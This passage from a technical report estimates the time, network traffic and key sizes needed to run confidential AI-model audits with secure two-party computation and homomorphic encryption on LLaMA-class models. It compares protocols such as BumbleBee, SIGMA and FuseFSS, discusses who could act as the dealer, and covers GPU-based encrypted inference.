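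Measurements on an eight-token prompt include almost none of the work that grows with the square of the prompt length. Each attention head computes 64 exponentials per layer for eight tokens and 16,384 for 128. Exponentials cause 2% of the traffic in the LLaMA-7B run and 21% in the GPT2-base run with 128 tokens.

Multiplying the eight-token run by 16 gives an estimate of 127 minutes and 100 GB for a LLaMA-7B pass on 128 tokens. This may overstate the time, because some of the work in a very short run doesn't depend on the number of tokens, but it also doesn't account for softmax work growing faster than the number of tokens.

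The other estimate starts from GPT2-base at 128 tokens. LLaMA-7B has about 54 times as many weights, so the weight products would take 52 minutes instead of 58 seconds. It also has 7 times as many attention heads, counted over all layers, and evaluates nearly 10 times as many activation functions. Scaling the remaining 125 seconds of GPT2-base by these factors adds 15 to 20 minutes, and scaling the traffic gives roughly 47 to 63 GB. The traffic estimate is probably too low, because SiLU in the LLaMA-7B run used about twice as many bytes per evaluation as GeLU in GPT2-base.

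On machines like those of Lu and colleagues, a reasonable planning range for one 128-token pass is therefore one to two hours and 50 to 100 GB. The time is 8 to 16 times the headline figure.

Memory may limit the audit before time does. Rathee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference*, ran BumbleBee's protocol on OpenLLaMA-3B, which has three billion weights, using machines with 128 GB of memory. The protocol needed so much memory that they could only test prompts of 64 tokens. Lu and colleagues' machines had twice as much memory, but LLaMA-7B is more than twice as large as OpenLLaMA-3B, and the one-pass audit uses prompts twice as long.

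### What each further token costs

A generated token takes much longer than the roughly one minute per token found by dividing 7.96 minutes by the eight prompt tokens. Li and colleagues timed secure passes over different numbers of new tokens on FLAN-T5-XL, a Google model with about three billion weights, using a 1 gigabit per second link with a 10 millisecond delay each way. Passes over one to four tokens took about the same time. Eight tokens took 1.2 times as long as one, and 16 tokens took 1.5 times as long.

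The number of rounds is the same for one token as for 16. A ciphertext that holds up to 8,192 values takes as much work to process when it is mostly empty as when it is full, and a single token in FLAN-T5-XL fills only 2,048 of those places.

If the same ratio held for LLaMA-7B, a pass over one new token would take about 6.6 minutes, and a 256-token answer would take about 28 hours. The pass could take less time on the link that Lu and colleagues used, where the shorter delay makes up less of the fixed time. The time per token would rise as the text gets longer.

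Li and colleagues use the flat cost to speed up generation. The client, which would be the auditor, drafts several tokens with a small public model on its own machine. The two parties then check the whole draft in one secure pass through the private model. For a drafted token with probability q under the public model and p under the private model, the parties draw a random number r between 0 and 1 and accept the token if r·q is at most p. They keep every token before the first rejection and draw one more from the private model, so they get a token even if they reject the whole draft. The resulting text has the same probabilities as text from the private model alone.

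For example, if the model accepts four tokens of an eight-token draft, it produces five tokens in 1.2 times the time of an ordinary pass, a speed-up of 4.2. Li and colleagues measured speed-ups of 2.1 to 6.0 across three pairs of models, including Vicuna-7B with drafts from much smaller LLaMA models.

In an audit, this method shows the auditor the private model's full answer and not only a score, because the public model has to continue from that answer as it grows. Li and colleagues also train the public model to imitate the private one, which raises the share of accepted tokens. A developer might refuse to do this, because it would give the auditor a small model trained on the private model's behaviour.

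### Other runs above a billion weights

Rathee and colleagues also estimate 6.5 minutes and 240 GB for a model with seven billion weights, but their estimate is for SIGMA, which needs a dealer, so it doesn't apply to protocols run by the two parties alone. They extrapolated it, without showing the calculation, from a result of 23 seconds and 15.9 GB on a model with 137 million weights and a 1,024-token prompt. The resemblance to BumbleBee's 7.96 minutes is a coincidence, because that run had no dealer and used a prompt 128 times shorter.

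In measurements of this family of protocols on OpenLLaMA-3B, multiplications took 92% of the time, while comparisons, rounding and similar steps made up 72.5% of the traffic. This is the same pattern as in LLaMA-7B, on a link 16 times as fast.

They also found that secure inference takes much less time and traffic for models that a developer has fine-tuned from public weights. Each party can multiply its own share by a public weight without sending anything, so only the private changes need cryptography. In a method called LoRA, the developer trains these changes as two thin matrices added to each public weight matrix. For a matrix with 3,200 rows and columns, this cuts the number of secure multiplications by a factor of 25. The first pass over a prompt became 4.9 times faster and each later pass 2.2 times faster. Alternatively, the developer can change only the last layers and let the auditor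 run the earlier ones without cryptography. Changing only half of the layers roughly halved time and traffic.

These savings apply only if the developer has already trained the model this way. Retraining it for the audit would produce a different model from the one in use. Rathee and colleagues' modified models also typically kept just over 90% of the fully fine-tuned performance. The savings are not available for a model trained from scratch, because it has no public weights to exploit.

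Graphics processors (GPUs) could shorten the runs by speeding up matrix products, which take 335 of the 478 seconds in the LLaMA-7B run. Making them 20 times faster would reduce the run to about 160 seconds, a threefold gain, because the other operations would still take 143 seconds. Published GPU results are rare. The survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) cites two studies, with speed-ups of 15.0 and 22.9 times over ordinary processors on BERT-base. One is SIGMA, so its gain doesn't carry over to protocols that use homomorphic encryption for matrix products.

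The evidence for large models is also less varied than the number of papers suggests. Lu and colleagues, Rathee and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all used SecretFlow's SPU software, and the first two measured the same protocol. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) examined 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and found that most results were for BERT-sized models with two semi-honest parties. The largest model under conventional protection had 13 billion weights, and that run used SIGMA's dealer.

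Das and colleagues also checked whether published results can be compared. Of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems, 395 share a workload, and only one pair also matches in its security assumptions, accuracy and way of counting costs. Protocol improvements contributed to the reported gains in 49 of the 62 papers, but every headline speed-up also depended on something else, such as a smaller model, different hardware or a weaker baseline. An auditor should therefore compare systems by running them on the same machines, as Lu and colleagues did with BOLT.

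All the measured figures below come from Lu and colleagues, and a dash marks a figure they do not give. The table leaves out systems such as PUMA, which assume a third computing party. "Own" hardware means the figure comes from the system's own paper. The last row is the scaled estimate from above.

| System | Model | Prompt tokens | Tokens produced | Hardware | Time at 1 Gbps, 0.5 ms | Time at 400 Mbps, 4 ms | Traffic |
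|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | BERT-base | 128 | none (label) | own | about 34 min | – | 76.5 GB |
| Iron | BERT-large | 128 | none (label) | own | about 92 min | – | about 220 GB |
| CipherGPT | GPT2-base | 256 | 1 | own | – | – | 14 GB |
| BOLT | BERT-base | 128 | none (label) | two 64-vCPU machines | 8.89 min | 16.90 min | 59.61 GB |
| BumbleBee | BERT-base | 128 | none (label) | two 64-vCPU machines | 2.55 min | 4.86 min | 6.40 GB |
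| BumbleBee | BERT-large | 128 | none (label) | two 64-vCPU machines | 6.19 min | 9.81 min | 16.37 GB |
| BumbleBee | GPT2-base | 64 | 1 | two 64-vCPU machines | 1.48 min | 2.05 min | 2.77 GB |
| BumbleBee | GPT2-base | 128 | 1 | two 64-vCPU machines | 3.06 min | – | 6.61 GB |
| BumbleBee | LLaMA-7B | 8 | 1 | two 64-vCPU machines | 7.96 min | – | 6.27 GB |
| BumbleBee, estimate | LLaMA-7B | 128 | 1 | two 64-vCPU machines | 1–2 hours | – | 50–100 GB |

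## Per-item figures for protocols that use keys from a dealer

SIGMA, a system by Gupta and colleagues, ran a 128-token prompt through Llama2-7B in 23 seconds. BumbleBee would need an estimated one to two hours for a pass of that size. But SIGMA relies on a dealer that sends each party about 255 GB of fresh random keys for every item, and the 23 seconds don't include the time to generate or send them.

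### One comparison, step by step

The sign test in the two-digit example uses numbers that wrap at 100, with 50 to 99 standing for negative values. The hidden value is 83, which represents −17, and the parties hold the shares 35 and 48. Before the test, the dealer draws a random mask, 46, and gives the parties shares of it, 71 and 75.

Each party adds its two shares and sends the result to the other. The auditor sends 35 + 71 = 106, which wraps to 6, and the developer sends 48 + 75 = 123, which wraps to 23. Both now know the masked value, 6 + 23 = 29. As with the masks of a Beaver triple, this number reveals nothing about the value it hides.

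The dealer knows the mask, so it can work out in advance the right answer for every possible masked value. With a mask of 46, masked values from 0 to 45 and from 96 to 99 come from negative numbers, and all others come from nonnegative ones. The dealer writes these 100 answers as a list of ones and zeros. It sends the auditor a list of 100 random bits and the developer the same list with the bits flipped wherever the answer is 1, so each list is random on its own.

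Both parties then look up the entry for 29 in their own lists, without exchanging any messages. Suppose the auditor finds a 1 and the developer a 0. The bits differ, so the hidden value is negative, but neither party knows this because each sees only its own bit. The two bits are shares of the answer, and the parties use them in the next step.

A list for 48-bit numbers, the size SIGMA uses for Llama2, would fill 35 TB. Function secret sharing compresses each list into a key of about 680 bytes, from which a party can compute the one entry it needs. Each key contains a random seed and 129 bits for each of 40 levels of a binary tree. A party follows the branch that leads to the masked value and scrambles the seed with the AES cipher at each level. The dealer builds the two keys so that the parties' results cancel everywhere except on the branch to one secret point, which marks the threshold.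 This gives the parties shares of whether the masked value lies above or below the threshold.

The parties communicate only to reveal masked values. Revealing a one-bit result takes two bits, one in each direction. SIGMA therefore uses about 34 bytes of online traffic per GeLU on BERT-base, compared with about 400 in BumbleBee.

SIGMA computes SiLU by taking zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, then subtracting a small correction. At SIGMA's precision the correction is zero outside the range from −16 to 16, and it is the same for x and −x, so a table of 1,024 entries covers it. Three comparisons determine the input's sign and whether it lies in that range. Each comparison acts on the same masked value shifted by a known constant, so all three can share one comparison key. For GeLU, which works the same way with a smaller table, this shrinks the keys by a factor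 of 1.8 compared with SIGMA's CPU version.

### Measured time, traffic and accuracy

Gupta and colleagues used two machines, each with one Nvidia A6000 graphics processor, 46 GB of graphics memory and 1 TB of main memory. All figures are for one next-word prediction from a 128-token prompt.

| | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Online time at 9.4 Gbps, 0.05 ms | 23.09 s | 37.59 s |
| Online time at 305 Mbps, 60 ms | 5.72 min | 8.34 min |
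| Online traffic | 12.07 GB | 18.90 GB |
| Keys | 255.41 GB | 419.01 GB |
| Time to generate the keys | 20.13 s | 40.57 s |
| Time to send the keys at 9.4 Gbps | 217.37 s | 356.61 s |
| LAMBADA accuracy in plain PyTorch | 70.17% | 73.14% |
| LAMBADA accuracy in SIGMA | 69.92% | 72.99% |

An earlier version of the paper by Gupta and colleagues reported 27 seconds and 271.65 GB of keys for Llama2-7B, and some later work still quotes those numbers.

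SIGMA's accuracy is within 0.25 points of PyTorch, the standard software for running such models, on 5,153 items. The standard error of the one-pass audit is 0.64 points, so SIGMA's approximations would rarely change a verdict. SIGMA's software can run a model in the same fixed-point arithmetic without cryptography, and the outputs are identical to those of the secure protocol to the last bit. A developer could therefore measure its own model's loss of accuracy before the audit, at far lower cost.

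Plain PyTorch takes 0.37 seconds for the same Llama2-7B pass, so the online phase is about 62 times slower. SiLU, softmax and normalisation account for only 5.2 of the 23 seconds. On BERT-large, moving keys from main memory to the graphics processor takes half the time and communication another 28%, so a faster graphics processor helps little. Ma, Li and Schmid reran SIGMA on a much newer Nvidia card for *FuseFSS* (2026), and times fell by only 6 to 12% on four BERT and GPT models.

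Secure rounding after every matrix product also adds overhead to SIGMA. CrypTen, an older system that also uses a dealer and graphics processors, rounds with almost no overhead, but according to Gupta and colleagues, later work showed its method to be insecure. Even with less rounding overhead, CrypTen is 12 to 19 times slower than SIGMA on smaller models, and it runs out of graphics memory on Llama2-7B. If a system is claimed to be faster, an auditor should ask which rounding method it uses.

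### How online traffic grows with the model

Llama2-13B has nearly twice as many weights as Llama2-7B but causes only 1.57 times as much online traffic. The traffic follows the number of activation evaluations, which is

**layers × feed-forward width × tokens**

For Llama2-7B this is 32 × 11,008 × 128, or 45.1 million, and for Llama2-13B it is 40 × 13,824 × 128, or 70.8 million. Dividing the traffic by these counts gives the same result for both models, about 267 bytes per activation. The same calculation gives other values for other kinds of model:

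| Model | Activations at 128 tokens | Online traffic | Bytes per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 4.7 million | 0.99 GB | 210 |
| BERT-large | 12.6 million | 2.64 GB | 210 |
| GPT-2 | 4.7 million | 0.82 GB | 174 |
| GPT-Neo (1.3 billion weights) | 25.2 million | 4.03 GB | 160 |
| Llama2-7B | 45.1 million | 12.07 GB | 268 |
| Llama2-13B | 70.8 million | 18.90 GB | 267 |

The rule therefore works only between models with the same layout. SiLU accounts for 33 of the 267 bytes. Most of the rest comes from rounding matrix products and from other steps whose size grows in proportion to the feed-forward width. The figure would change in a model with a different ratio of feed-forward width to token vector length.

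Ma and colleagues treat the traffic that Gupta and colleagues report for SIGMA as what one party sends, and double it when they estimate times on a slower network. But the reported figures fit better if they already count both directions. SIGMA's communication formulas count two bits for revealing one bit. Also, at 305 megabits per second, sending 18.90 GB in one direction would take 496 seconds. The whole Llama2-13B run took 8.34 minutes, which would leave almost no time for computation or network delay.

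If half the traffic flows each way, the slow-network run of Llama2-7B spends about 160 seconds sending data. Most of the remaining time is network delay, which implies roughly 2,700 communication rounds, or over 80 per layer. On that link, each generated token would take more than two and a half minutes even if the machines computed instantly.

### The size of the keys

The keys are 21 times as large as the online traffic. Gupta and colleagues define key size as the storage for one party's key. Lu and colleagues evidently do too, since their figure of 34.4 GB for SIGMA's total traffic on BERT-base matches two 16.69 GB keys, the size given in the earlier version, plus 0.99 GB of online traffic. Counting both parties' keys and the online traffic in the same way gives about 523 GB per item for Llama2-7B, five to ten times the 50 to 100 GB estimated for BumbleBee.

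The 217 seconds for sending the keys equals 255.41 GB divided by 9.4 gigabits per second, so the figure appears to be calculated for one party's set rather than measured. If the dealer has a separate 9.4-gigabit link to each party, each item takes 20 seconds to generate the keys, 217 to send them and 23 to run, or 4.3 minutes in total. If both sets share one link, the total is 8 minutes. On the 305-megabit link, sending one set would take nearly two hours, while the online phase takes 5.7 minutes.

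At 1 gigabit per second, sending both sets of keys and the online traffic over a single link takes about 70 minutes. That is within BumbleBee's estimated range for the same pass, so SIGMA's advantage depends heavily on how fast the keys can be sent. The dealer can deliver the keys before the audit, which moves the wait earlier but does not reduce the traffic.

The published sizes are probably in binary gigabytes (2³⁰ bytes), which would make them about 7% larger in decimal gigabytes. When Ma and colleagues reran SIGMA on BERT and GPT models, they got key sizes 1.074 times those Gupta and colleagues reported, which is the ratio between the two units. With this correction, the keys for Llama2-7B would be 274 GB per party, and the traffic per activation would be 287 bytes.

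### Longer prompts and written answers

Ma and colleagues also measured SIGMA's keys for LLaMA-7B, which has the same layer sizes as Llama2-7B, at 16, 32 and 64 tokens. The results were 71.63, 95.74 and 146.10 GB. A curve through these three points is

**keys in GB = 48.2 + 1.44 n + 0.0014 n²**

where n is the number of tokens. At 128 tokens it gives 255.4 GB, and Gupta and colleagues report 255.41.

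The constant, 48.2 GB in binary gigabytes, equals eight bytes for each of the 6.48 billion weights in the model's layers, so it very likely consists of the masks for the weights. The weights are the same for every item, so this part may be reusable, but the comparison keys are not. The n² term comes from attention.

Online traffic also grows faster than prompt length. On GPT-2, Gupta and colleagues measured 0.82 GB for 128 tokens, 5.30 GB for 512 and 15.95 GB for 1,024. The same kind of curve fits these figures closely, with about 71 bytes for each pair of tokens in each attention head. Applying that curve to Llama2-7B gives roughly 63 GB for a 512-token prompt and 160 GB for 1,024 tokens.

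Rathee and colleagues' estimate of 240 GB for a model of this size is higher. It matches GPT-2's traffic at 1,024 tokens multiplied by 15, the ratio of Llama2-7B's traffic to GPT-2's at 128 tokens. But Llama2-7B has only seven times as many attention heads as GPT-2, so the part of the traffic that grows with the square of the sequence length should be only seven times as large.

Gupta and colleagues measured whole prompts only and did not time the generation of an answer. With a cache of past tokens, a written answer would need about the same keys as one pass over the prompt and answer together, because it covers the same pairs of tokens. This assumes that one set of weight masks serves for the whole answer. The per-item figures for a model like Llama2-7B would then be:

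| Item from the | Tokens, prompt and answer | Online traffic | Keys per party |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass audit | 128 | 12 GB | 255 GB |
| Written-answer audit | 768 | about 110 GB | about 2 TB |
| Long-reasoning audit | 22,000 | about 37 TB | about 700 TB |

Only the first row is measured. The last row extends the curves to more than 20 times the longest prompt they are based on, so it gives only the order of magnitude. Storage is already a problem for the written-answer audit. The keys for its 512-token prompt alone take up about 1.15 TB per party, more than the main memory of the machines Gupta and colleagues used, so the parties would have to read the keys from disk as they go.

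### What FuseFSS improves

In SIGMA, each function, such as SiLU or the exponential, has its own hand-written protocol with separate comparisons and keys. FuseFSS instead describes every function as a list of intervals with a simple polynomial for each. The parties then evaluate two keys on the masked input. One returns shares of all the comparison results, and the other returns shares of the coefficients for the interval that contains the input. Neither party can tell which interval that is.

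The number of comparisons has to be the same for every input, or the key size would reveal something about the mask. Padding the keys to a fixed size raised the time for one GeLU step from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds. Even so, activation steps were 1.6 to 2.5 times as fast as in SIGMA, and the keys were five to six times smaller.

Gains for whole models are smaller, because matrix products take as long as before. On BERT and GPT models with 128 tokens, Ma and colleagues report speed-ups of 1.24 to 1.50 times, 9 to 16% less online traffic and keys that are 20 to 24% smaller. On LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, with prompts of 16 to 64 tokens, the speed-up was 1.05 to 1.22 times and the keys were 4 to 9% smaller. Part of the difference arises because FuseFSS leaves the weight masks unchanged. Extending their measurements for LLaMA-7B to 128 tokens gives about 228 GB of keys, 11% less than SIGMA needs.

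A slower network also reduces the gain. On BERT-base, FuseFSS is 1.40 times as fast as SIGMA in the direct measurement. At 1 gigabyte per second with a 0.5-millisecond round trip, Ma and colleagues estimate 3.36 seconds for FuseFSS and 3.99 for SIGMA, a speed-up of 1.19 times.

FuseFSS treats model weights as public unless stated otherwise. In its setting, a client splits a private prompt between two servers that run a known model. An audit, however, must keep the developer's weights secret. Ma and colleagues say that their method also works with hidden weights, since it changes only the steps between matrix products. Their LLaMA key sizes suggest that the measured runs did hide the weights. FuseFSS's keys contain the same constant 48.2 GB as SIGMA's, apparently for weight masks, which a protocol with public weights would not need. An auditor should still confirm that the weights were hidden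 before relying on the figures.

### Who could be the dealer

The dealer needs to know only the model's architecture and the length of the prompt. It sends keys and receives nothing, so on its own it learns nothing about the items or the weights. The two parties therefore need to trust it much less than they would a third party that runs the test itself.

Neither the auditor nor the developer can be the dealer, because either could then unmask the other's data. If an outside dealer colludes with the developer, the developer learns the test items run so far, but the auditor can write new ones. If the dealer colludes with the auditor instead, the auditor can recover all the weights after a single item, because it sees every weight in masked form during the computation. The developer therefore has more reason to be strict about who the dealer is.

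Collusion is also hard to detect because it can consist of passing on one file after the audit, and the parties can record all the masked values while the protocol runs. The dealer's masks therefore remain dangerous until it deletes them, which outsiders can't easily verify. Anyone who stole the masks would be as dangerous as a dishonest dealer if either party cooperated.

A suitable dealer is an organisation that neither side would trust with its data but that both believe would not conspire with the other. The dealer might be a university, a standards body or a cloud company with no stake in the result. A government agency is a weaker choice when the auditor belongs to the same government, since one authority could direct both. The operator of an evaluation platform could also be the dealer. Rajore and colleagues' platform, TRUCE, already issues a one-time certificate for each evaluation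 so that the parties can identify each other. If the operator also publishes the leaderboard, though, a developer may question its independence.

The parties could also run the dealer's program inside a processor that locks out its own operator. That processor would hold only random keys, so breaking into it would expose the weights or items only if the attacker also had one party's records. Or the parties could generate the keys together, without a dealer. Gupta and colleagues mention both general and specialised two-party protocols for this, but they measured only the version with a dealer, so their figure of 20 seconds for key generation can't be used to estimate how long the alternatives would take.

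The semi-honest setting assumes that the dealer makes the keys correctly. A dealer that sent faulty keys could change the score without seeing any data. Guarding against this takes a stronger protocol that uses more computation or communication.

The dealer has to deliver hundreds of gigabytes per item, so it also needs a fast connection to both parties. Putting all three in the same data centre is the simplest way to provide this, but Huang and colleagues' objection to shared sites would then apply to the dealer too.

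## Per-token figures for computing on encrypted prompts with GPUs

SIGMA needs a dealer, and protocols that exchange shares in every layer need a good network. An auditor can avoid both by sending an encrypted prompt, on which the developer runs the whole model alone. Processing 128 encrypted tokens with a Llama model of seven or eight billion weights now takes between about 20 seconds and two minutes on eight GPUs. Generating an answer is still very slow, and the fastest published figure for a model of that size is 33 seconds for each token after the first.

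### How the developer computes on ciphertexts

Nearly all recent systems use CKKS, a homomorphic encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers. A CKKS ciphertext typically holds a vector of 32,768 numbers. Developers can add two such vectors, multiply them entry by entry, or rotate the entries of one, and they have to build everything else from these operations.

To multiply the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by an encrypted vector (5, 6), the developer writes the matrix as two diagonals, (1, 4) and (2, 3). Multiplying the vector by (1, 4) entry by entry gives (5, 24). The developer then rotates the vector to (6, 5) and multiplies it by (2, 3), which gives (12, 15). Adding the two results gives the correct product, (17, 39), without the developer seeing any of the encrypted numbers.

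Like the share-based protocols, CKKS stores each number with a scale factor that the developer has to divide out after every multiplication. This also keeps the noise small, but it uses up part of the ciphertext's modulus, the number at which its arithmetic wraps around. The settings in *Cachemir* allow 13 multiplications in a row before the developer has to bootstrap the ciphertext. Bootstrapping enlarges the modulus, which adds multiples of the old modulus to the hidden numbers. In the two-digit example, a hidden 7 might become 307. The developer then removes these multiples with a polynomial that approximates the remainder after division, which turns 307 back into 7. This takes another 15 multiplications in a row, so one bootstrap takes far longer than any other operation.

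*Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) counts 5,890 bootstraps for a 128-token prompt in Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. At the paper's speed of 19.5 milliseconds per bootstrap on one Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU, the bootstraps alone take about 115 seconds.

The developer also has to encode its weights as large polynomials, which take up 112 TB for Llama-3-8B. Jayashankar and colleagues compress them to 982 GB using repeating patterns in the encoding. This still exceeds the memory of eight H100s, so their software keeps the weights in main memory and loads each layer shortly before the GPUs use it.

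The method requires little traffic per prompt. The auditor first sends the developer evaluation keys, which allow rotations and multiplications but not decryption. Jayashankar and colleagues put their size at 10 to 50 GB, but the same keys work for the whole audit. A 128-token prompt, at 4,096 numbers per token, fills 16 ciphertexts of at most about 24 MB each. SIGMA needs hundreds of gigabytes for a prompt of this length.

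These 16 ciphertexts contain the vectors that the model assigns to the tokens, so the auditor needs the table of those vectors, which is part of the developer's secret weights. To keep the table secret, the developer can use a private table lookup, in which the auditor encrypts one vector per token, each as long as the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the prompt then fills 500 ciphertexts instead of 16. These ciphertexts can be much smaller than 24 MB each if they leave room for only one or two multiplications and the developer bootstraps the result.

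### Polynomials in place of softmax and SiLU

To compute softmax with polynomials, Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, take four steps:

1. Shift the scores so that all of them are negative or zero, and divide them by four.
2. Approximate the exponential of each with a polynomial of degree 15.
3. Divide the resulting vector by its length and square every entry.
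4. Repeat step 3.

Each round of squaring doubles the scores in the exponent, so two rounds undo the division by four. The main calculation uses only eight multiplications in a row.

A polynomial is accurate only within the range it was fitted to, and Llama models sometimes produce extreme values. Inputs to normalisation reached 2,244 in Park and colleagues' tests. Putting a few fixed tokens in front of every prompt cut this maximum to 7.65, because the model produces its most extreme values when it first processes such tokens. Park and colleagues also rotate the model's internal coordinates so that none is persistently large. Neither change requires retraining.

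The evidence on accuracy is thinner than for SIGMA. Park and colleagues ran a simulation on unencrypted data with artificial noise, and Llama-2-7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed at 5.49. Jayashankar and colleagues checked their encrypted runs on multiple-choice questions without worked examples, because 128 tokens were too few for standard benchmarks.

Audit items may also differ from the texts that researchers used to choose the ranges. Park and colleagues note that a polynomial turns an input outside its range into an even larger output, which could ruin the answer to that item. The score would then understate the model's ability. Jayashankar and colleagues list unusual and adversarial inputs as a question for future work. An auditor can look for such failures beforehand by running the secret items unencrypted through an open Llama model with the same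 polynomials.

### Llama-2-7B on eight gaming cards

Park and colleagues used a server with eight Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming cards and 1 TB of main memory. They report 85 seconds for the prompt and 33 seconds for each further token. A prompt can have up to 4,096 tokens, of which only the last 128 are encrypted.

Both times are estimates. Park and colleagues timed the second of the model's 32 layers, which took 2.66 seconds for the prompt and 1.03 seconds for a later token, and multiplied by 32. The estimates leave out the final step that turns the last layer's output into scores, and the choice of the next token. The same calculation for four cards gives 145 and 38 seconds. Doubling the number of cards cuts the prompt time by about 40%, but the time for each later token by only 13%.

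Each token draws only on earlier ones, so the developer can run the public part of the prompt unencrypted at ordinary speed and store its keys and values. The encrypted tokens still have to attend to all of these keys and values, but multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number is much faster than multiplying two ciphertexts. Park and colleagues also arranged this step so that it needs almost no bootstraps.

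An auditor can make the instructions and any few-shot examples (solved questions that show the model what to do) public, and encrypt only the test item at the end. The developer then processes the public part once for the whole audit. The examples must not come from the secret set. The public part reveals what kind of test it is, so an auditor who wants to hide the subject of the test has to encrypt the instructions too.

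The 128 encrypted tokens hold roughly 100 English words. The one-pass audit fits because its prompts are exactly 128 tokens long. The 512-token prompts of the written-answer audit fit only if at least 384 of those tokens can be public. A reading test with a long secret passage does not fit.

### Faster runs since then

Park and colleagues compare their 85 seconds with the 295 seconds that Jayashankar and colleagues first reported for a 128-token prompt in Llama-3-8B on eight H100s. The conference version of *Cerium* updates that figure to 62 seconds and reports 43 seconds on eight B200s, a newer Nvidia card. These times are for the whole model with all 128 tokens encrypted, but they cover only the first new token. One H100 takes 370 seconds for the encrypted prompt and 0.03 seconds for an unencrypted one, a factor of about 12,000.

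*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that automatically divides the computation among several GPUs. The team applied it to the method in a revised version of Park and colleagues' paper, reimplementing the method because its code is not public. With 128 encrypted tokens and two public ones, Llama-3-8B took 35.5 seconds on eight RTX 4090s, 25.3 on eight H100s and 21.6 on eight RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards. The revised paper reports 20 seconds on eight cards. These are the most reliable figures for the method because two teams with separate programs got nearly the same time, but they don't show how much time a long public prompt adds.

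Eight cards sharing one item were less than four times as fast as one card. An auditor with many items would therefore finish sooner by giving each card its own item, if the server's memory can supply all the cards at once. One RTX 4090 takes 133 seconds per item, so eight working separately would finish an item every 17 seconds on average.

Some of the software is public, so an auditor and a developer can measure these times on their own machines. Jayashankar and colleagues have released their software. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents another program, which runs all 32 layers on a 128-token prompt with a single H100.

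### Generating text, and mixing methods

For later tokens, the developer has few numbers to process at once, so much of each ciphertext stays empty. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *ROSETTA* that softmax, SiLU and normalisation take over 70% of the time per generated token in *Cachemir*. They moved some of these steps to TFHE, an encryption scheme that handles one number at a time but can apply any function by table lookup while it bootstraps.

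CKKS and TFHE suit different parts of softmax. With 1,024 past tokens, softmax needs 1,024 exponentials, which CKKS can compute together, but only one reciprocal, which CKKS computes slowly. In Yu and colleagues' example, softmax took 44.1 seconds in CKKS alone, 57.9 in TFHE alone, and 22.2 with only the reciprocal in TFHE.

A TFHE table has too few entries for accurate results, so Yu and colleagues split the range into segments and store a straight line for each interval instead of a constant. In their example, 1/x between 0.1 and 2, one table with four entries is wrong by up to 70%. Two such tables, one for the steep part of the curve, reduce the maximum error to 33%, and replacing the constants with straight lines reduces it to 5.9%. In simulations on unencrypted text, the full method raised the perplexity of Llama-3-8B by 1.6% on average. An earlier mixed system with single tables raised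 it by 30%.

Yu and colleagues estimate that Llama-3-8B with 512 past tokens takes 5.2 minutes per generated token on one A100, an older data-centre card, compared with 8.2 minutes for *Cachemir*. They got both figures by adding up the times of separate parts, which can miss the time it takes to move data. Jayashankar and colleagues' full Llama run on one B200 took 3,334 seconds before they organised the memory transfers and 275 seconds afterwards. *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also speeds up TFHE tables on graphics cards, but only for nonlinear layers, not a whole model.

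In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) measured complete generation steps, but on a much smaller model. The 12-layer GPT-2 small took 544 seconds per generated token on one H100. For Llama-3-8B, they calculate that each token needs 4,260 bootstraps, which alone would take 26 minutes. Each of their bootstraps takes 368 milliseconds, 19 times as long as those of Jayashankar and colleagues on the same kind of card. At the faster speed, 4,260 bootstraps would take about 83 seconds. The comparison is rough because the two programs use different settings, but it suggests that much of the gap between published times comes from the software.

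Short interactive steps can replace bootstrapping altogether. In *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the developer uses CKKS for matrix products, and the parties then convert the result to secret shares for softmax, GELU and normalisation. Converting the shares back produces fresh ciphertexts. Zhu and colleagues report 2.6 times less online traffic than BumbleBee, and on BERT-base they were 3.5 times as fast as THOR, which uses only encryption. That lead may not last, because You and colleagues ran THOR's method 24.5 times as fast as the original paper did. The interactive steps make the time depend on the network again. Zhu and colleagues tested only GPT-2 and BERT models.

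A dash in the table marks a time that the source does not report.

| Source | Model | Encrypted tokens | Cards | Prompt | Each later token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | last 128 of up to 4,096 | 8 RTX 4090 | 85 s | 33 s | one layer timed, times 32 |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 8 H100 | 62 s | – | whole run |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | last 128 of 130 | 8 H100 | 25 s | – | whole run |
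| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | last 128 of 130 | 1 H100 | 95 s | – | whole run |
| *Cachemir*, timed by Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 512 | 1 A100 | – | 8.2 min | parts added up |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 512 | 1 A100 | – | 5.2 min | parts added up |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | about 32 | 1 H100 | 77 min | 9 min | whole run |
| Kanpak and Unat | Llama-3-8B | about 32 | 1 H100 | – | over 26 min | bootstraps only |

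### Choosing the next token

After the last layer, the developer holds an encrypted score for every token in the vocabulary but cannot read the scores. In most systems, the auditor decrypts them, picks the next token and sends it back encrypted. The auditor therefore sees every score at each step, which can expose part of the weights.

The scores are the product of the model's last weight matrix and a hidden vector, which has 4,096 entries in these Llama models. Once the auditor has 4,096 sufficiently different sets of scores, it can work out that matrix, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. The one-pass audit would give it 5,153. For multiple-choice questions, the developer can prevent this by multiplying all scores except those of the answer letters by zero before returning the result.

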